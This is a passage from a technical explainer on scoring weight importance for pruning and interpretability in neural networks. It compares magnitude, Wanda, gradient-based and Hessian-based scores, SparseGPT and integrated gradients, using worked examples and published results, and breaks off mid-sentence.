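A unit receives only the product of a weight and its input, so a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small one, as $w_2$ contributes more than $w_1$ in the four-weight example. A simple fix to the magnitude rule is to multiply each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input before ranking. This requires running the network once over some data, but no gradients.

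### How training couples a weight to its input

Inputs also influence how large a weight becomes in the first place. Write $z$ for a unit's weighted sum before it passes through $f$, and $\delta$ for the *error signal*, the rate at which the loss on an example changes as $z$ rises. Since $z$ contains the term $w_i x_i$, nudging $w_i$ moves $z$ by $x_i$ times as much. Averaged over the training data, the gradient is therefore

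$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}[x_i\,\delta].$$

At the stationary point of L2-penalised training this gradient equals $-\lambda w_i$, so the weight settles at

$$w_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[x_i\,\delta].$$

If two inputs carry the same signal and are active equally often, the larger one also gets the larger weight, and magnitude ranks them in the same order as the product does. Rarity breaks this agreement. For an input that is zero except on a fraction $p$ of the data, the average runs mostly over zeros:

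$$w_i = -\frac{p}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[x_i\,\delta \mid x_i \neq 0].$$

With $\lambda = 0.0005$, two inputs might compare as follows.

| | Rare input | Common input |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is active | 1 token in 10,000 | 1 token in 2 |
| Value when active | 10 | 0.5 |
| Error signal when active | −0.1 | −0.002 |
| Resulting weight | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Contribution when active | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The weight on the rare input is five times smaller but contributes four times as much when its input appears. To a first approximation, removing it would raise the loss on those tokens by 0.2, while removing the other would raise it by 0.001 on the tokens where its input is active. AdamW reduces this effect because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, and a rare input makes both small.

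### The Wanda score

The best-known rule of this kind is Wanda (short for "pruning by weights and activations"), which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to unit $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of $x_j^2$ over every token in a small sample of text, the *calibration data*. Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same unit, which form one row of the weight matrix, and removes the same fraction from every row. It prunes the layers in order and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it. The weights that remain keep their values.

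Removing only the weight $W_{ij}$ changes the unit's weighted sum by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, and the squared score $S_{ij}^2$ is the sum of the squares of these changes over the calibration data. The Wanda score therefore measures a weight's contribution to its unit's weighted sum, not to the network's output.

This ranking also solves most of the rescaling problem. Rescaling a ReLU unit by $c$ leaves the scores of its outgoing weights unchanged, because the weights shrink by $c$ while the unit's activation grows by $c$. The scores of its incoming weights all grow by $c$, but these weights are ranked only against one another, so their order stays the same. If the whole layer were ranked together, rescaling could change their order relative to the weights of other units.

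For a set $R$ of weights removed from the same row, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j \in R} w_j x_j\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{j \in R} w_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] + \sum_{\substack{j,k \in R \\ j \neq k}} w_j w_k\,\mathbb{E}[x_j x_k].$$

Wanda minimizes the first sum but ignores the second, which contains the cross terms between inputs, where cancellation shows up.

In the four-weight example, the scores are 0.3, 2.0, 4.0 and 4.0 (with the norm averaged over the data, which scales all the scores equally). Keeping three weights removes $w_1$, which gives an output of $2.0\,s$ and an error of 0.09, compared with 4.0 when ranking by magnitude. Keeping two weights leaves $w_3$ and $w_4$, which cancel, so the output is zero and the error is 5.29. Ranking by magnitude does better here, with an error of 4.0.

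The score chooses a worse pair to remove than magnitude does because it ignores the signs of the contributions. It removes $w_1$ and $w_2$, which have the lowest first sum of any pair, $0.09 + 4 = 4.09$, but their cross term of $+1.2$ raises the error to 5.29. Magnitude removes $w_2$ and $w_4$, for which the first sum is $4 + 16 = 20$, but these two contributions have opposite signs, so the cross term is $-16$ and the error is only 4. Ignoring sign also causes trouble when only one weight is kept. $w_3$ and $w_4$ tie for the highest score, yet keeping only $w_3$ gives an error of 2.89 and keeping only $w_4$ gives 39.69.

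The score rarely does this badly on large language models. Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of several models, without retraining, and measured perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. SparseGPT, the strongest earlier method, takes the cross terms into account and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

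| Model | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | about 300,000 | 11.27 | 11.02 |

In the language model OPT-13B, removing 20% of the weights by magnitude raised perplexity from 10 to about 9,000, while removing the same share with Wanda left it unchanged. Wanda also took only half a second to score LLaMA-7B, compared with over three minutes for SparseGPT.

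The score only partly explains this success. In a further test on LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues again removed half of the weights, but varied which weights were ranked against one another.

| Weights ranked together | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| All weights into one unit | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| All weights out of one input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The last row is the same for both rules because weights on the same input share a norm. Grouping by input is enough to improve magnitude from 17.29 to 8.86 without any data. It guarantees that every input keeps half of its connections, so much of the damage from ordinary magnitude pruning probably comes from nearly cutting off a few important inputs. The best grouping depends on the network. In two image classifiers, ranking over the whole layer was slightly better than ranking within each unit.

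### Outlier activations and super weights

If all of a unit's inputs had the same norm, Wanda would rank its weights in the same order as magnitude pruning. Its advantage depends on how much the norms differ, and in large language models they differ greatly. Earlier work that Sun and colleagues build on found that, from about 6 billion parameters upwards, a few dimensions of the hidden state carry values around 100 times larger than the rest. Zeroing these dimensions badly damages the model's predictions. A weight of 0.01 on such a dimension adds as much to a unit's sum as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one, but magnitude pruning would remove it among the first.

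Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested the two signals separately in *AWQ*, a paper on quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. They rounded the weights of OPT models to 3 bits but kept 1% of the channels at the original precision, where a channel is all the weights that multiply one input. They chose these channels by activation size, by weight size, or at random.

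| Perplexity | Original | All rounded | 1% kept, by activation | 1% kept, by weight size | 1% kept, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing by activation removed most of the damage in all three models. Choosing by weight size was hardly better than chance, and in the largest model it was worse. However, the test's design favours activations. Rounding introduces about the same error in a large weight as in a small one, so the error in the output depends almost entirely on the activation. Removing a weight, by contrast, causes an error proportional to its size, so magnitude does help in choosing which weights to remove.

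The most extreme case is a single weight in an early MLP layer of Llama-7B, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Removing it raises perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowers average accuracy on seven tasks from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 other largest weights instead, some of them larger than this one, raises perplexity only to 6.08 and lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point.

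Magnitude did not lead them to this weight. They ran the model on one prompt and looked for a layer where both an input and an output of the MLP's last matrix spike. When an output value is enormous, one product usually dominates its sum:

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik}\,W_{jk},$$

where $i$ is the token. The position of the input spike gives $k$, the position of the output spike gives $j$, and together they identify the weight. The researchers then removed it and repeated the search until the spikes were largely gone. Most models had at most three such *super weights*, and the highest count was six.

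The super weight produces a huge activation, which the residual stream carries through all later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Restoring this activation after removing the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Removing the weight makes the model favour filler words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, but without the weight the most likely word is "the", at 9%.

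The super weight is large enough to survive any ordinary magnitude threshold, so this result does not show that selecting by magnitude discards a vital weight. But thousands of other weights are of similar size, so magnitude alone can't distinguish it from them. That matters little for a mask that keeps half the network but a lot for a circuit of a few dozen weights.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in each (in OLMo-1B, from 13 to about 48,000). In five other models, which had no published list, they zeroed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix, with no measurable effect. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, so large magnitude alone does not make a weight critical. The two groups contain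 different models, though, and the second group may have no super weights for any method to find.

The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages tested, so the critical positions do not seem to depend on the text. But a weight's importance in a finished network is evidently a bad guide to whether it is worth training. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked positions lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised it to 64%. The random comparison is a single run, but the gap is large.

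Models also differ in how much they depend on a single outlier. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One of its channels has activations up to five times larger than the next-largest outlier at every position in the text. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing that channel makes the model produce repetitive loops, whereas removing the top channel of Llama-3.1-8B, where no channel dominates, lowers accuracy only slightly.

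The input norm can also miss an outlier, depending on where in the network one measures it. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports that layer normalisation greatly shrinks the largest activations before they reach the attention layers. Wanda scores weights by the inputs they receive, so it may not rate the weights applied to these dimensions as important.

### Pruning and sparse autoencoders

Perplexity measures how well a pruned model still predicts, but interpretability researchers also need its internal activations to mean what they meant before. They often interpret activations with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) asked whether an SAE trained on the original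 model still works after pruning.

Their analysis starts from the change that pruning makes to a layer's output. If $\Delta W$ is the change in the weight matrix, the average squared change in the output, which they call the perturbation energy, is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average product of every pair of inputs. Magnitude pruning minimises the same expression with $\Sigma$ replaced by the identity matrix, as if all inputs were equally large and unrelated. Wanda keeps the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which contains the size of each input, and drops the cross terms. SparseGPT uses the whole matrix.

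If $e_0$ is the SAE's mean squared error on the original activations, its error after pruning is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{e_0} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon\right)^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the SAE's output can change as its input changes. This is an upper limit, so a larger $\varepsilon$ permits more damage but does not guarantee it.

The experiments mostly support the case against magnitude. The results below are averages over all 26 layers of gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with half the weights removed. The second measure is how well researchers can use the SAE to remove an unwanted shortcut, such as a classifier's use of gender to guess a profession. The third is how well they can disrupt one concept without affecting others.

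| | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the SAE explains | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing a shortcut | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Disrupting one concept only | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Wanda beat SparseGPT on eight of the nine measures for this model, although SparseGPT should rank first in theory. Accounting for the cross terms did not help here, and the rest of the theory does not explain why. The case against magnitude is also weaker in another model, Mistral-7B, where magnitude pruning did not reduce the ability to remove shortcuts.

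Magnitude pruning can seriously damage an SAE without lowering its general scores much. In the middle layers of gemma-2-2b, it lowered one standard score for how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964, but it cut the score for removing shortcuts by more than half, from 0.305 to 0.130.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trains separate SAEs on the original and the pruned model and checks which features appear in both. Rare features survived far better than frequent ones, in every model and with both pruning methods tested. The argument that weights serving rare inputs stay small and are therefore pruned first could still hold, because a feature can remain recognisable in the activations after some of the weights that use it are gone. But given this result, we can't assume that whatever pruning destroys first was rare.

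### Weighting connections by how often both ends are active

When a network is described in terms of features, the *virtual weight* $V_{st}$ is the direct linear effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. Unlike ordinary weights, virtual weights can be large between unrelated features, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features and so features must share directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, calls such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

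Many of these connections are never used. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the researchers had earlier found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work therefore multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two ends are together. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the activations of the two features, the *expected residual attribution* (ERA) is

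$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Wanda looks only at the size of the source. ERA also requires the target to be active, so a large virtual weight between two features that never occur together scores zero.

ERA still favours common features, because it averages over all tokens. The *target-weighted* form (TWERA) corrects for this by dividing by the target's average activation:

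$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Suppose a target is active on 1 token in 100, always with an activation of 5, and a source with a virtual weight of 0.3 has an activation of 4 on half of those tokens. ERA is then $0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.006$, and TWERA is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. If the target becomes 100 times rarer and everything else stays the same, ERA falls to 0.00006 but TWERA remains 0.6. TWERA is therefore the better choice for explaining a rare behaviour.

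Both measures miss connections that work by keeping a feature switched off. A feature for a familiar name might suppress a feature for "I don't know who this is" so well that the two are never active together, and the connection between them would then score zero. The measures also assume that a large effect on a feature means a large effect on the model's output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* replaces them with Fisher effectiveness, which estimates the effect on the output, but reports that the measures are quite similar.

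### Calibration data and the rest of the network

Sun and colleagues found that Wanda needs very little data. With a single calibration sequence, LLaMA-7B with half its weights pruned reached a perplexity of 7.46, close to the 7.26 it reached with 128. SparseGPT needed more data, and its perplexity with one sequence was 10.22. Wanda's results were also nearly identical across five different random samples. All of these samples came from C4, a general collection of web text. The tests therefore show that the score is easy to estimate on general web text, but not whether it would select the same weights for one particular behaviour.

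The rare and common inputs in the earlier table show why it might not. Over general text, the root mean square is $\sqrt{0.0001 \times 10^2} = 0.1$ for the rare input and $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.35$ for the common one, which gives their weights Wanda scores of 0.02 and 0.35. The weight on the rare input therefore scores about 18 times lower than the weight on the common input, compared with five times lower by magnitude. On text where the rare input is always active, its weight scores 2.0, while the weight on the common input still scores about 0.35. A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour should therefore measure the norms on examples of that behaviour, because norms measured on general text can lead to a worse selection than magnitude alone.

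Choosing the right examples still leaves a difficulty with inputs that hardly vary. For an input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared score per token is

$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = w^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2).$$

This is the effect of zero ablation, so an input that always equals 5 gets a high score even though it carries no information about which quotation mark to print. Replacing the norm with $\sigma$ gives the corresponding score for mean ablation, which is zero for that input. The choice matters because of outlier activations. The outlier channel in LLaDA-8B seems to act much like a constant that the network has learned to add, so the weights applied to it can score highly for every behaviour without explaining any of them.

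The score also measures a weight's effect only on its own unit. A weight can dominate its unit's sum even if the unit has little effect on later layers, and damage can build up from one layer to the next. Gupte and colleagues found that pruning caused the least perturbation energy within the middle layers of gemma-2-2b, yet the SAEs there suffered most. They suspect that the middle layers inherit the damage from earlier ones. When they pruned the early layers less and the later ones more, keeping the average at 50%, the perplexity of the Wanda-pruned model fell from 212 to 148. Both figures are poor, but the improvement came entirely from changing how much of each layer was pruned, which Wanda's score does not determine.

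The evidence for Wanda also comes mostly from masks that keep about half of the weights, far more than any circuit does. At 70% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B rose to 84.5. *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing scores perform much worse when used to remove a large share of the weights, and links this to layers that depend heavily on a few very large weights. A rule that keeps the same share of every unit's inputs cannot find a circuit as small as the one for quotation marks, because it never drops a unit. A researcher would have to choose the units another way, and could then use the score to prune the connections between them.

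## Estimating a weight's effect from gradients and curvature

The Wanda score measures a weight's effect on its own unit but not on the network's output. Ablation measures the effect on the output directly, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion runs. Estimating the effect of removing each weight from derivatives takes much less computation, because one ordinary run plus one *backward pass*, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight.

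### The loss near the trained weights

The estimates come from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to weight $i$ (its gradient), and $H_{ij}$ the second derivative with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. The second derivatives form a matrix called the *Hessian*. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$, meaning how fast the slope changes as that weight moves. If each weight changes by $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

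$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Removing weight $i$ alone means $\delta_i = -w_i$, with every other change zero:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -w_i\,g_i + \frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\,w_i^2.$$

The main scores keep different parts of this expansion.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient | $\lvert w_i g_i\rvert$ | curvature is negligible |
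| Optimal Brain Damage | $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$ | the slope is zero and weights don't interact |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_i^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$ | the slope is zero and the other weights can adjust |
| Magnitude | $\lvert w_i\rvert$ | the slope is zero, weights don't interact, and every weight has the same curvature |

In the four-weight example, let the loss be the error $E$. The full unit has zero error, the lowest possible value, so every gradient and every first-order score is zero. The curvature scores are 0.09, 4, 16 and 16. These exactly equal the errors from removing each weight alone, because $E$ is a quadratic function of the weights and the expansion therefore has no higher-order terms. The curvature scores are also the squares of the Wanda scores, so both methods rank the weights the same way.

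The slope is no longer zero once a weight is removed. Without $w_1$, the output is $2.0\,s$ and the error is 0.09. The first-order term predicts that also removing $w_4$ will reduce the error by 2.4, which is impossible because the error can't be negative. The curvature term adds 16, and the total of 13.6 is the true increase.

### Weight times gradient

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, derive the first-order score by multiplying every weight $w_j$ by its mask entry $c_j$, which is 1 in the full network. Instead of setting each entry to 0 in a separate run, they compute how fast the loss changes as the entry starts to move away from 1:

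$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

The SNIP score is the absolute value of this product, divided by the sum of the absolute values over all weights, which doesn't affect the ranking. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr drop the sign because they prune networks before training, when a connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction may be worth keeping. In a trained network the sign is useful because it separates weights that support a behaviour from weights that work against it.

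Weight times gradient avoids the rescaling problem of magnitude. If rescaling a ReLU unit makes a weight $c$ times larger, its gradient becomes $c$ times smaller, so the product stays the same. Rescaling also leaves the two curvature-based scores in the table unchanged.

Gradients, and hence all the first-order scores, can be far from zero at the end of training if they are measured on something other than the full training set. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that this is true of the calibration data used to prune language models, because those data come from outside the training set. There is a stronger reason to expect nonzero gradients on a single behaviour, because training brings them close to zero only on average over all the data. If a behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000 and a weight's gradient there is 0.5, an average gradient of −0.00005 on the remaining tokens is enough to cancel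 it.

Researchers can also differentiate the output instead of the loss. In the four-weight unit, each weight times the derivative of the output is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly the weight's contribution. The scores for $s = +1$ are 0.3, 2.0, 4.0 and −4.0. All four change sign when $s$ does, so they average to zero over the data unless one takes absolute values first.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used this approach to find circuits in image classifiers. They replaced the loss with the activation of one feature (a channel in a convolutional layer) and scored *kernels*, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. They kept the original weights of the kernels in the circuit because they wanted circuits that already existed in the network.

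They tested 60 features in each of five networks. For each feature, they scored the kernels on 2,000 images, kept between 99% and 0.1% of them, and measured how well the feature's activations in the resulting circuit correlated with the original ones. Three gradient-based scores, including SNIP's, performed about equally well, and all three outperformed magnitude in every network, even one trained with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. In one case, keeping 13 of 12,864 kernels gave activations that correlated highly with the original feature's.

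The comparison is fair to magnitude because the magnitude rule also excluded kernels with no path to the feature. But a large kernel can reach the feature only through weak connections. Its gradient is then small, which neither its magnitude nor the size of its input would reveal. The tests used the same images for selection and evaluation, so the correlations may be somewhat too high.

Two papers also provide direct evidence that first-order estimates track the effect of removal. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found significant agreement between the estimated and true importance of neurons in image classifiers. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) tested groups of weights in a model that predicts the energy of atomic structures. The paper summed the signed estimates for all removed groups and compared the total with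 the actual change in energy on 500 structures. The estimates became less accurate as more of the model was removed, but stayed strongly correlated with the actual changes.

### Gradient size alone

The gradient by itself measures something different from weight times gradient. It gives the effect of moving every weight by the same tiny amount, whereas removal moves a weight of 5 fifty times as far as a weight of 0.1. Suppose a network's output is simply the product of its weights, as it would be for a signal passing through one connection per layer:

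$$g = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial w_j} = \frac{g}{w_j}, \qquad w_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_j} = g.$$

With three weights whose product is 1, the scores are as follows.

| Weight | Gradient | Weight times gradient | Drop in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is largest for the smallest weight, so it ranks the weights in the opposite order to magnitude. Weight times gradient gives all three equal credit, which is right for ablation, since setting any of them to 0 breaks the chain. The weight of 5 would deserve more credit than the weight of 0.1 if each were instead compared with 1, the value that passes the signal on unchanged, because 5 amplifies the signal and 0.1 shrinks it.

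Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested gradient size in transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer. The models learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye then tested them on longer lists. For each of the 20 components (16 heads and four MLP layers), the score was the average size of the gradient, adjusted for the number of weights:

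$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_i} L_b\rVert,$$

where $B = 50$ is the number of batches and $N_i$ is the number of weights in component $i$. Ye compared the resulting ranking with the loss of accuracy when each component's output was replaced by its mean. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation.

The average correlation was 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal, but only 0.27 over ten runs on sorting, where individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting. In the sorting models, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients but little effect when ablated alone, while heads in the last layer tended to have small gradients but a large effect.

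Ye attributes part of the mismatch to redundancy. Removing the overrated components one at a time lowered sorting accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, whereas removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, 14 times as much. Part of that ratio reflects the number of components removed together, since the 3.1 points is the average effect of removing one. The joint result also complicates the claim that gradients overrated these components, because they clearly mattered as a group. Single ablation did not reveal their importance, just as it did not reveal that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

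These results are evidence against ranking whole heads and MLP layers by gradient size. They don't test weight times gradient on single weights, and the product example shows that this score can disagree completely with gradient size. But both scores have the redundancy problem, because neither accounts for the effect of removing several parts together.

### Curvature and the case against magnitude

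Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace the assumption that magnitude equals saliency. They defined the saliency of a weight as the increase in training error when it is deleted, and estimated it with three simplifications. They assumed that training had converged, so that the slope was zero, that the error was nearly quadratic, and that deleting several weights would cost the sum of the individual costs. What remains is

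$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\,w_i^2.$$

The network for recognising handwritten digits in "Optimal Brain Damage" had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had 6.5 million entries. The paper's score for each weight needs only the diagonal, which takes about as much computation as the gradient.

If every weight has the same curvature $h$, the score becomes $\frac{1}{2}h\,w_i^2$ and ranks the weights by magnitude. For a squared error on one unit's output, the curvature along a weight is twice the mean square of its input, so the curvatures are equal only if all the inputs have the same mean square. Large language models don't meet this condition because they have outlier activations.

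In the digit network, deleting weights by saliency raised the training error significantly less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve didn't fit on the same chart. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the actual error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to interactions between the deleted weights, and to higher-order terms that matter more for larger weights. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on either the training or the test data.

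Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that ignoring interactions was a serious mistake, because the Hessians of all the networks they examined had large entries off the diagonal. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes one weight $q$ and changes all the others to limit the damage. It finds the set of changes $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_q = -w_q.$$

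The solution gives both the adjustment and the remaining increase in error:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $e_q$ is a vector with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The procedure deletes the weight with the smallest $L_q$, applies the adjustment, and repeats. If the Hessian is diagonal, $L_q$ reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score.

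Hassibi and Stork's clearest evidence against magnitude comes from a network with nine weights that computes XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Deleting the weight selected by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage left the network unable to compute XOR, even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a weight the network did not need, and its adjustment of the remaining weights brought the error back to zero. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting points, the older methods sometimes selected a correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

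They also pruned networks for the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks based on logical rules.

| Task | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

In a network that learned to pronounce English text, pruning and retraining reduced the number of weights from 5,546 to 1,560 and the test error from 5,259 to 4,701. Hassibi and Stork suggested that the pruned MONK's networks were simple enough to recover the logical rules from them, an early case of pruning for interpretability. Because these larger tests compare pruned networks with unpruned ones, they show that the method works but not how much worse pruning by magnitude would have done.

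### Adjusting the other weights

The inverse of a full Hessian is out of reach for a large language model, since a billion weights would give $10^{18}$ entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, avoid this by treating each layer separately. They look for a mask $M$ and new weights $\hat W$ that keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data close to the original ones:

$$\min_{M,\,\hat W}\ \lVert WX - (M \odot \hat W)X\rVert^2,$$

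where $X$ contains the layer's inputs and $\odot$ applies the mask entry by entry. This error is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for removing one weight at a time. SparseGPT moves through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right, and after each removal adjusts only the weights further right in the same row. With this fixed order, all rows can share one sequence of inverse matrices.

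This correction works well for compression. In OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, removing half the weights by magnitude raised perplexity on WikiText from 8.35 to about 43,000. SparseGPT removed the same share in about four hours on one GPU and reached 8.21, slightly better than the original, though Frantar and Alistarh note that the improvement seems specific to that dataset. Later methods still build on this correction. *ROSE* (2026), for example, changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights.

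A perplexity below the original's is welcome in a compressed model, but an interpreter wants to understand the original, and a pruned model with a different perplexity is not computing quite the same thing. The four-weight unit shows how far the computation can depart from the original. All its inputs carry the same signal, so any single weight can produce the full output of $2.3\,s$ once it has a suitable new value.

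| Weight kept | Original value | Adjusted value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3.0 | 23 | $2.3\,s$ |
| $w_2$ | 0.4 | 0.46 | $2.3\,s$ |
| $w_3$ | 1.0 | 0.575 | $2.3\,s$ |
| $w_4$ | −0.8 | 0.46 | $2.3\,s$ |

Keeping $w_2$ requires only a small change, from 0.4 to 0.46, but keeping $w_4$ requires reversing its sign, so a weight that opposed the output now produces all of it. All four subnetworks have zero error, so we can no longer use the error to tell which weights the original unit relied on.

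Ranking by the Optimal Brain Surgeon score without changing the weights doesn't solve this. The score estimates the damage that remains after the other weights have compensated, and in this example they can always compensate completely. The score also requires the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist here. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. All four scores are then close to zero, and their differences rank the weights from highest to lowest as $w_1, w_3, w_4, w_2$, which is the order by magnitude. The full procedure, which also adjusts the remaining weights, would delete $w_2$ first and, if continued, would end with only $w_3$, reset to 0.575.

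The Hessian is still useful without any adjustment because it includes the cross terms that Wanda leaves out. The quadratic estimate for removing $w_3$ and $w_4$ together is $16 + 16 - 32 = 0$, which is correct because the unit can lose both without harm. But every set of weights has its own estimate, so finding the best set still requires a search.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

All the scores so far use derivatives at the trained weights, but removal takes a weight all the way to zero. If the slope changes a lot on the way, the estimate can be far off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one input,

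$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient-based score for the input is also zero, even though setting the input to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is called *saturation*.

The loss of a language model saturates when the model is confident. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the correct one has a logit 8 higher, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-8}) \approx 0.0003$. If one weight supplies the entire difference, removing it raises the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate is 0.0027, about 260 times too low, and adding the curvature term raises it only to 0.013. Differentiating the logit difference instead of the loss avoids this error, but not errors caused by saturation inside the network.

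*Integrated gradients*, the remedy proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

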